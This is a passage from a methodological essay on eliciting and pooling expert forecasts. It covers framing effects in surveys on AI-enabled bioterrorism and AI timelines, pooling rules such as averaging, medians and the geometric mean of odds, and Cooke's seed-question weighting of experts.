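0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

Because r can't be negative, q can be at most 20%. Most respondents didn't expect AI to pass until after 2030, which fits a low q. If q is 10%, r is 0.17%, so a coherent expert who assumed that AI would fail the test should cut the plain estimate by almost half. Asking respondents for q and r as well would show whether they reasoned this way. Giving the plain and conditional questions to separate random groups would show how much of the increase comes from seeing the two questions together.

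Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a similar increase for attacks by individuals or very small groups by multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps. His estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6% for the two cases. They were responding to Righetti's own analysis, so they may have anchored on his estimates. Their ranges were also wide, from 0.1% to 3.3% for the higher-risk case.

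### When the condition had already come true

The virology condition was soon met. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that by April 2025 it matched a group of top virologists. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply that they should raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

That substitution is not automatically justified, because respondents who expected AI to pass after 2030 were imagining a surprise, and probably a world in which AI was improving unusually fast in every way. They may also have thought the test was harder, or closer to real laboratory work, than it was. Someone who learns that AI has passed could either raise their estimate of the risk or decide that the test measures less than they had assumed.

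A later survey suggests that forecasters did not move to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result. Their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. This is what one would expect if part of the earlier increase to 1.5% came from the question, but it doesn't prove that the 1.5% was inflated, because the panel was different and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime.

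The same respondents forecast the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

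Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The samples were too small to be sure of this ranking. Specialists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, 65 of the respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Much stronger models have come out since the trial, so its result is a poor guide to what AI can do for novices now.

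The institute also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. The median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. Evidence that AI makes novices five times as successful in a real laboratory roughly doubled the estimate, whereas passing a troubleshooting test had multiplied it by five in the earlier study. The laboratory result should be more alarming, since it measures something much closer to the danger. The panels had different members, but they had also just been thinking about different things, and a group that has seen AI fail to help may find a disaster harder to picture.

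### One year or many

The two biosecurity panels estimated the risk for a single year, while the XPT questions covered the whole period up to 2100. If the yearly risk p stays constant, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 31% | 68% |

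Under this assumption, a 0.3% annual risk and a 20% lifetime risk are equivalent, but only the annual figure sounds negligible. To find out whether people treat them as equivalent, an organiser has to ask the same group for both estimates.

The XPT comes close to such a test. When its teams discussed natural pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, they mostly cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. But the median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biological-risk experts. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, those forecasts imply yearly risks of about 0.05% and 0.11%, roughly a sixth and a third of the historical rate.

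Williams takes this to mean that most forecasters thought the risk had fallen, and many of them cited vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Others pointed to more travel and changing land use, which would raise the risk. A sixfold fall is possible, but the forecasters may also have neglected the length of the period, like those who gave a regime the same chance of collapsing within three months as within six. The organisers could have distinguished these explanations by asking the same people for the risk in a typical year of this century.

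When people see several dates together, their answers can be fairly consistent with each other. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the medians were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that, which is sensible for a danger that people gradually learn to control. Assuming slow progress, the medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2%, and the implied yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050.

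The formula for converting a yearly risk into a long-run one can also overstate the long-run risk when an expert is unsure what the yearly risk is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers can already make a pandemic virus, in which case the risk is 3% a year, and a 90% chance that they never will, in which case it is zero. Her estimate for next year is 0.3%. Over 75 years, the formula gives 20%, but she should answer 9%, because the risk accumulates only in the first case. A colleague who is sure that the risk is 0.3% every year would answer 20%. The two experts give the same answer to the yearly question, so only a question about the longer period would reveal their disagreement.

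## Combining forecasts: means, medians and odds

Organisers usually publish one figure for a whole panel, so they need a pooling rule, a formula that combines several forecasts into one. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues reviewed the many proposed rules in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) and found no agreement on which is best. The simplest rules treat all respondents alike.

### Four rules

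The linear pool with equal weights is the ordinary average. If n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order.

To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each expert's probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), so 10% becomes 1/9. The analyst then multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result o back into a probability with o / (1 + o). Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, and converting the average back to a probability gives the same answer.

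Quantile averaging applies when each person has given a whole CDF. If Qᵢ(p) is the year when person i's curve reaches probability p, the pooled curve reaches p in the year (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n.

Adamczewski shows how the first and third of these differ with two experts who say 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, the square root of the product is about 1/30, and the geometric mean of odds comes to 3.2%. If the more optimistic expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, the average barely moves, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. (With two people, the median is the same as the average.)

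### Why the experts disagree

The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. The average is correct when one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging in this case, using the same forecasts of 1% and 10%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Changing the 1% to 0.1% should make little difference, because nearly all of the probability comes from the case where the higher forecast is right.

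Experts may instead hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts share a prior π, the probability both gave before seeing any evidence, and each then sees something independent of what the other sees. Tammet and colleagues show that the pooled odds should be o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π, where o₁ and o₂ are the two experts' odds. If the prior is 1% and both experts have moved up to 10%, the pooled odds are 1/9 × 1/9 × 99, or 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. The pooled probability is so much higher because someone who knew both experts' evidence would be far more alarmed than either expert. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 10%. With a prior of 50%, the same two forecasts should pool to 1.2%.

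For an event with no precedent, experts have no agreed prior, so the same pair of answers could justify almost anything between those figures.

Experts may also have pictured different causes of a disaster. Suppose one gives a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered virus and another gives a 3% chance of a catastrophe from AI. Averaging their forecasts gives 3%, but the chance of at least one of these catastrophes is between 3% and 6%, and 5.9% if the two are independent.

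Checking whether pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% is a poor way to choose a pooling rule, because it can miss differences between rules. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the average is 55%, the geometric mean of odds gives 57% and the product of the odds gives 63%, so all three count as a "yes".

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

An analyst can average experts' CDFs vertically or horizontally on a graph with years on the x-axis and probability on the y-axis. Vertical averaging averages the experts' probabilities at each year, while horizontal averaging, also called quantile averaging, averages their years at each probability.

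Suppose three experts each spread their probability evenly over a period. Expert A expects the event between 2030 and 2040, B between 2040 and 2060, and C between 2070 and 2090. By 2050, their cumulative probabilities are 100%, 50% and 0%, which average 50%. But they reach 50% in 2035, 2050 and 2080, and the average of those years is 2055.

| Pooling rule | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
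| Average the probabilities | 2033 | 2050 | 2084 |
| Average the years | 2048 | 2055 | 2062 |
| Median, in either direction | 2042 | 2050 | 2058 |

Averaging the years, which are quantiles, gives an 80% chance that the event happens between 2048 and 2062, a period that A and C both rule out. Averaging the probabilities gives a wide range that reflects their disagreement. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two averages always have the same mean, which is 2055 here, and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance.

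With an odd number of experts, the median forecast is the same whether the analyst combines probabilities for a fixed date or dates for a fixed probability. If three experts' median probability for 2050 is 50%, at least two of them give the event at least a 50% chance by 2050. Those two experts' 50% dates are no later than 2050, so the median 50% date can't be later either. The same reasoning works in reverse. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, showed that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, proved it for any odd number of experts. With an even number, the analyst has to average the middle two answers, which can make the results differ slightly.

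Researchers disagree about whether averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles is more accurate. If every expert is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that is too spread out, because it adds their disagreement to the uncertainty each already stated. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. But *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested quantile averages on data from 49 expert studies. A test of statistical accuracy rejected them in 28 studies at the usual 5% threshold, and in 15 of those even at 0.1%.

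Cooke's evidence seems more relevant to unprecedented events. Economic forecasters answer the same questions repeatedly and soon see the results, whereas experts on ice sheets or pandemics usually don't, and their ranges tend to be too narrow. Averaging their probabilities widens the ranges.

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, averaging the curves along a sloping line and using past forecasts to choose the slope. They tested this on weekly COVID-19 deaths, where outcomes are known within weeks, but there are no past outcomes for the arrival of human-level AI to use in choosing a slope.

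### The 2023 AI survey again

Grace and colleagues combined the AI researchers' curves by averaging the probabilities at each year. Adamczewski tried other rules on the same answers, and two of them did not work.

Averaging the answers in years gave absurd results. The mean time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was 784,000 years. About three answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would be enough to produce the FAOL mean.

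The geometric mean of odds failed because of zeros and ones. One answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, one answer of 100% makes it 100%, and a group that contains both has no pooled probability. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves came so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 0 or 1. Computers can store a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁸ accurately but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so an extremely confident "yes" is treated as certain when an equally confident "no" is not.

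Analysts can avoid this by winsorising, or replacing the most extreme answers with a less extreme limit, but the choice of limit affects the result. In the fixed-year format, at least half of the respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years. Replacing those zeros with 0.01% instead of 1% would divide the pooled odds by about ten. Adamczewski found that the average used by Grace and colleagues roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey asked for dates at 10% and 90%.

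He settled on the median. It reaches low probabilities at later dates than the average does, and high probabilities at earlier dates, because the answers are lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents thought FAOL very unlikely, but a minority thought it likely enough to pull the average well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. In a group this divided, the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds.

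Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, on the grounds that they are two framings of the same question.

| What the analyst pools | Rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the 50% date of FAOL, slightly later than he calculated. The move to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions. When he applied the median and his more flexible curves to each question separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The choice of rule matters much more for the 80% date of FAOL, because a minority put it so far off that the average stays below 80% until 2843.

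He argues for a single figure because readers will choose one anyway. Among 20 papers citing the survey, he found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of them gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier. But the two questions make different assumptions about science, so 2073 isn't quite a forecast of either event. The 2073 date also depends on giving the questions equal weight. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every person equally would have moved the combined date closer to 2047, the HLMI date.

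Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median improves on the average, but he is much more confident that a summary should show how widely people disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### A shift that everyone shares

Whichever of these rules an analyst picks, a framing effect that moves everyone the same way will survive the pooling. Let Lᵢ be the log-odds that person i would give in answer to a neutral question. Suppose the framing adds the same amount b to everyone's log-odds, and chance adds an error eᵢ that differs from person to person. The form then records Lᵢ + b + eᵢ. Averaging over n people gives

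average of the Lᵢ + b + average of the eᵢ.

The chance errors partly cancel. If they have a standard deviation of s, the average error of n experts is typically about s/√n, which shrinks as the panel grows. The shift b stays the same size however many experts answer, so it moves the geometric mean of odds by exactly b on the log-odds scale.

For example, take three experts and a framing that doubles everyone's odds, which makes b the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69.

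| | Neutral question | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 2.0% |
| Expert B | 5% | 9.5% |
| Expert C | 20% | 33.3% |
| Median | 5% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 8.7% | 14.9% |

When all the experts' estimates shift together, the median shifts with them. Their order doesn't change, so expert B is still in the middle and B's new estimate is the pooled answer.

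The average moves a little less, with its odds rising by a factor of 1.85 instead of 2. If every expert's log-odds shift by a small amount b, the log-odds of the average shift by b times the ratio of the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to P(1 − P), where pᵢ is each expert's probability and P is the average probability. This ratio is never more than 1. It is lowest when some experts are near 0% and others near 100%, because probabilities near either end change little for a given shift in log-odds, so disagreement reduces the shift in the average but does not remove it.

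The same is true of dates. If a format doubles the time until every date each person gives, it also doubles the time until the pooled 50% date, whether the analyst averages probabilities, averages years or takes the median.

A larger sample would have done little to reduce the gap between question formats in the 2023 survey. The two formats gave median probabilities of 50% and 30% for HLMI within 20 years, which are 0.85 apart in log-odds. The 15th and 85th percentiles of the fixed-year answers suggest a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds, so averaging 837 of them leaves a chance error of about 0.07. Ten times as many respondents would cut that error to about 0.02 but leave the gap at 0.85. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because they agreed more. The interval shows how precisely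 the survey measured the average answer to its questions, but not how different questions would have changed that answer.

Framing effects don't shift everyone equally. For example, the people who gave the earliest dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved less than the others. When shifts are unequal, the geometric mean of odds moves by the average of the individual shifts, measured in log-odds, and the median moves roughly as far as the people near the middle do.

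Evidence from forecasting tournaments fits this account. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and split each rule's effect on accuracy into noise reduction, bias reduction and better use of information. They used the Brier scale on which a 50% forecast scores 0.25. For untrained forecasters 30 days before the outcome, averaging probabilities improved the score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. Averaging also pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded information, which cancelled about 0.02 of that gain.

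They also tried averaging on the probit scale, a stretched scale much like log-odds. This avoided the loss and improved accuracy purely by reducing noise, while the forecasters' bias stayed about the same. The result is consistent with theory. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed mathematically that a crowd's advantage over an individual depends on how biased its members are and how correlated their errors are.

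Satopää and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the bias in a set of one-off forecasts without knowing the outcomes. The forecasts alone can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

### Averaging across formats

Since the question format shifts experts' answers, one remedy is to use several formats and average the results, as Grace and colleagues do. If one format shifts log-odds by a and another by b, the average of the two log-odds is off by (a + b) / 2. The errors cancel only if they are equal and opposite. If both formats shift answers in the same direction, the average is worse than the less biased format alone.

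For HLMI, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probability format, 34 years away in the fixed-year format and 24 years away in the combined forecast. The combined figure is the closest of the three to the right answer only if that answer is between about 20 and 29 years. Below that range the fixed-probability figure is closest, and above it the fixed-year figure is.

Averaging is still a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which format is better. The squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors, so its expected squared error is no worse than that of picking a format by coin toss.

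Combining answers from the two formats works badly when they are orders of magnitude apart. For example, the college graduates' median estimates of the risk of human extinction were 5% on the percentage form and 1 in 15 million on the odds form. The average of the two is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 17,000. The choice of pooling rule changes the result by a factor of more than 400, and neither result matches the median answer in either format.

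The average also depends on which question formats the organisers included. Combining the FAOL answers with the HLMI answers moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 without adding any information about AI, and including a third wording would move the date again.

The gap between the answers from different formats is more informative than their average. If two equivalent questions give dates 17 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 8.5 years or more, and averaging the dates hides this. According to AI Impacts, the organisers kept every framing in each round because earlier rounds had shown that answers were sensitive to framing, and they wanted to keep testing for this and reporting it.

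### Pushing forecasts towards the extremes

Extremising means moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1, which multiplies the log-odds by γ. With γ = 1.5, odds of 1/9 become 1/27, so a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%. Similarly, 90% becomes 96.4%.

The argument for extremising is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and cautiously stays near 50%, so the group has reason to be more confident than its average member. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Satopää and colleagues found similar gains for untrained forecasters from a method that usually extremises. For superforecasters, the method did no better than simple averaging, probably because they had already used most of the public information and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise.

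Extremising is risky for unprecedented events because it treats 50% as the starting point. In the earlier example, two experts each moved from a prior of 1% to 10% on independent evidence, and the correct pooled answer was 55%. Extremising their shared 10% with γ = 1.5 gives 3.6%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. An analyst should extremise away from the prior, but the experts may not share one.

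*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) applies a single weight to every expert's log-odds, which an analyst can do without knowing the prior. The weight should be high when experts have independent, informative evidence, and low when they share evidence or when each forecast includes the same prior. People who study AI risk or pandemics mostly read the same papers, which is a reason to use a low weight.

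Extremising also enlarges a shared framing shift. Multiplying everyone's log-odds by γ turns a shift of b into γb, so with γ = 1.5, a framing that doubled the odds multiplies them by 2.8. Extremising the two medians for HLMI within 20 years with the same γ leaves the 50% unchanged and lowers the 30% to 22%, which widens the gap between the formats.

Extremizing, which multiplies log-odds by a factor γ, could help with framing effects that pull everybody's log-odds towards zero, as percentage scales and equal shares may do. But the analyst would need to know how strong the pull was. Turning the graduates' 5% for extinction from any cause into their 1 in 15 million in the odds format takes a γ of 5.6, while turning their 2% for extinction through AI into 1 in 30 million takes 4.4. No single value fits both answers, even though they came from the same people, and nobody knows whether the odds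 format was the accurate one.

Satopää and colleagues also tested a rule that can remove a shared shift. It multiplies the pooled forecast by one number and adds another, both estimated from past outcomes. In their fullest model, this step accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias. But the rule needs many similar questions with known answers. Theirs came from a tournament, and every question they used was open for 180 days or less. The AI survey has 39 tasks, but so far outcomes are known mainly for those that AI achieved early.

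One suggestion for long-range forecasts is to give everyone the relevant base rate first and then average their answers. An unprecedented event has no base rate, and any substitute the organisers print, such as the odds of dying from lightning, can shift everyone's estimates in the same direction.

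## Weighting experts by test questions: Cooke's classical model

Equal weights make sense if the organisers can't tell which experts are better. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tries to identify the better experts by testing them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight in the pooled forecast. Cooke called this the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. Bamber and Aspinall used it for their ice-sheet forecasts, and volcanologists relied on it during the long eruption on Montserrat.

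### From seed questions to weights

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, but they don't know the answer by heart. In a study of food poisoning at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed, as they do for the questions of interest.

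The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that actually fell in each bin s₁ to s₄. With N seeds, the mismatch is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

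where an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up on a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer the same ten seeds.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Calibration score |
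|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.7 | 0.001 |

For expert A, the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true values but contained only four.

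The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because each bin must hold a whole number of true values. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of the medians, would score 0.55. Differences between high scores mean little, since perfectly calibrated experts get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The weights are still proportional to the scores, so an expert who scores 0.8 gets twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.4.

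An expert can avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method multiplies the calibration score by an information score that is higher for narrow ranges. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that bin k covers, the information for that seed is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), and the information score is the average over all seeds.

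Suppose the interval for a typical seed runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives quantiles of 20, 40 and 70, which have an information score of 0.39. Expert B gives 45, 50 and 60, which score 1.45. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives 0.83 × 0.39 = 0.32 for A and 0.0013 × 1.45 = 0.0019 for B, so A gets 99.4% of the weight. B can't make up for missed answers with narrow ranges, because calibration scores in a small panel often differ by a factor of 10,000, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

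The last step sets a cutoff, and experts with a calibration score below it get no weight. The software tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. The forecast is then a linear pool of the remaining experts, often only one or two people. Aspinall usually sets the cutoff low enough for everyone to keep some weight. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) says this practice doesn't quite fit the theory but has worked well.

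The argument for weighting experts is that they differ a great deal. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To test whether the differences were luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each simulated expert a randomly chosen colleague's answer to each seed question. The real panel's average score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. They estimate that luck may still fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

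### Testing the weights on the seeds

Real differences between experts don't guarantee that the weights improve the forecast. The easiest check is to score the weighted pool and the equally weighted pool on the seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in all but one, and its product of calibration and information was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted pool. But the analysts had used those same seeds to choose the experts and set the cutoff, so the comparison favored the weighted pool.

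Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights on some of the seeds and testing the pool on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In reply, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, set the weights on each half of the seeds and tested them on the other half. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1 in 800, but that figure assumes the two comparisons from each panel are independent, although they involve the same experts and the same seeds.

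Cooke also argued that removing one seed at a time is unfair to his method, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses have one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second one's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the pool looks about 100 times worse than it is. This is a fair complaint about the test, but in the example a single toss also changes the weights from equal to four-to-one, and a study with ten seeds has the same problem.

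Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most thorough test in 2014, trying every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies (1,022 splits for ten seeds). Performance weights did better in 45 of the studies. Colson and Cooke corrected small errors in the code and applied it to their 33 newer studies, concentrating on splits that used 80% of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, and their typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

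The weighted pool's advantage comes entirely from its narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, its average calibration score on the held-out seeds was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pool. Perfect calibration would average about 0.5, so neither score is bad, and the weighted pool is much more informative. But with ten seeds, this test leaves only two for scoring the pools, which is too few to tell much about whether a range is slightly too narrow. Experts on ice sheets and pandemics seem most prone to giving ranges that are too narrow, so a method that does better by narrowing ranges needs a stronger test.

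In Colson and Cooke's test, one of the seven studies where equal weights did better was a panel on ice sheets. The weights can also be very unstable. For the ice-sheet projections published in 2019, Cooke and colleagues analysed 20 experts and 16 seeds, and calculated the weights from every possible choice of 13 seeds. Eight experts got some weight under at least one choice, and seven of them got all the weight under some choices and none under others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights, although people who plan sea defences have to use one particular set.

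The weights matter less for best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of the plain average of the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling the full distributions, and the weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

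### Honesty, and whether weights can be trusted

Clemen also asked whether the scheme gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly on every question. It does not always do so. Suppose an expert knows all ten answers. Her honest ranges will contain every true value, however narrow they are, so her calibration score can't exceed 0.55. If she deliberately sets one range too high and another too low, she can raise it to 0.83. Cooke's theory guarantees only that honesty gives the best score on average over a long series of questions, and ten seeds are too few. In practice, organisers choose seeds that nobody knows by heart, which makes this trick risky.

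The usual alternative is to grade each answer with a rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty on every answer, and add up the results. Cooke objects that this can favour a badly calibrated expert. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) imagine two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days and use the same probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given a 15% chance, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given any chance below 50% and 99% of the days given any chance above 50%. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34, despite being much worse calibrated.

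Many people would prefer the second forecaster, who nearly always knows whether it will rain and whose only fault is being too cautious about saying so. The example therefore doesn't show that the Brier score is wrong.

Bolger and Rowe (2015) made a broader criticism in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because expertise is hard to measure reliably with a few questions. Cooke replied in a paper also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the large public record of experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

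The record has grown since then, and it is now hard to argue that experts' scores are mere noise. But Bolger and Rowe have a point about experiments. In the published studies, analysts who believe in the method choose the seed questions, and most answers to the questions of interest are unknown. An experiment could have one team write many questions with known answers, randomly pick some as seeds, and treat the rest as the questions of interest.

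### Too few seeds, and seeds that move together

Of the 49 studies, 21 used ten seeds, and none used more than 21 seeds. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the chi-squared curve is not a very good approximation with so few, and that it can detect only large differences between experts. Moving just one of expert A's true values from the second bin to the lowest, so that the counts are 2, 3, 4 and 1, lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.31 and A's weight before rescaling by more than 60%. More seeds would help, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that answering them takes up experts' time.

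More seeds help only if each one is separate evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, illustrates the problem with a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions of the world in 2016. If attacks surged everywhere that year, the same surge could surprise every expert up to eight times.

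Perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. In simulations where the seeds had a strong common cause, such experts did so 14% of the time with ten seeds and 68% of the time with 100. Adding more seeds makes the problem worse because the formula counts each one as new evidence. If every pair of seeds is correlated by at least 0.25, no number of them provides more evidence than about 15 independent ones. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth, Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seeds provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones.

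The simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with this smaller effective number. It raised one oil expert's score from 0.011 to about 0.11, but most of the experts in the three studies still scored badly. Other reasonable assumptions about how the seeds are linked gave quite different effective numbers, so the corrected scores are uncertain too. In the simulations, the corrected weights didn't improve the pooled forecasts and often made them slightly worse, because the original score, although it penalized every expert too much, still penalized the worst experts most.

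In the same simulations, the weighted pools did better without the cutoff. Calleo judged them with a standard rule for scoring quantiles, which differs from the model's own score. Without the cutoff, their errors on new questions were 13% to 19% smaller than those of equally weighted pools. With the cutoff, the weight went to one or two experts, and the errors ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger.

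Dependence also affects the cross-validation results. A random split divides seeds with a common cause between the training and test sets. An expert who expected the surge in attacks then scores well on both, even if the expectation was a lucky guess. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when splitting. Repeating the analysis of the 49 studies this way would show how much of the advantage remains.

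### What the weights do to a framing effect

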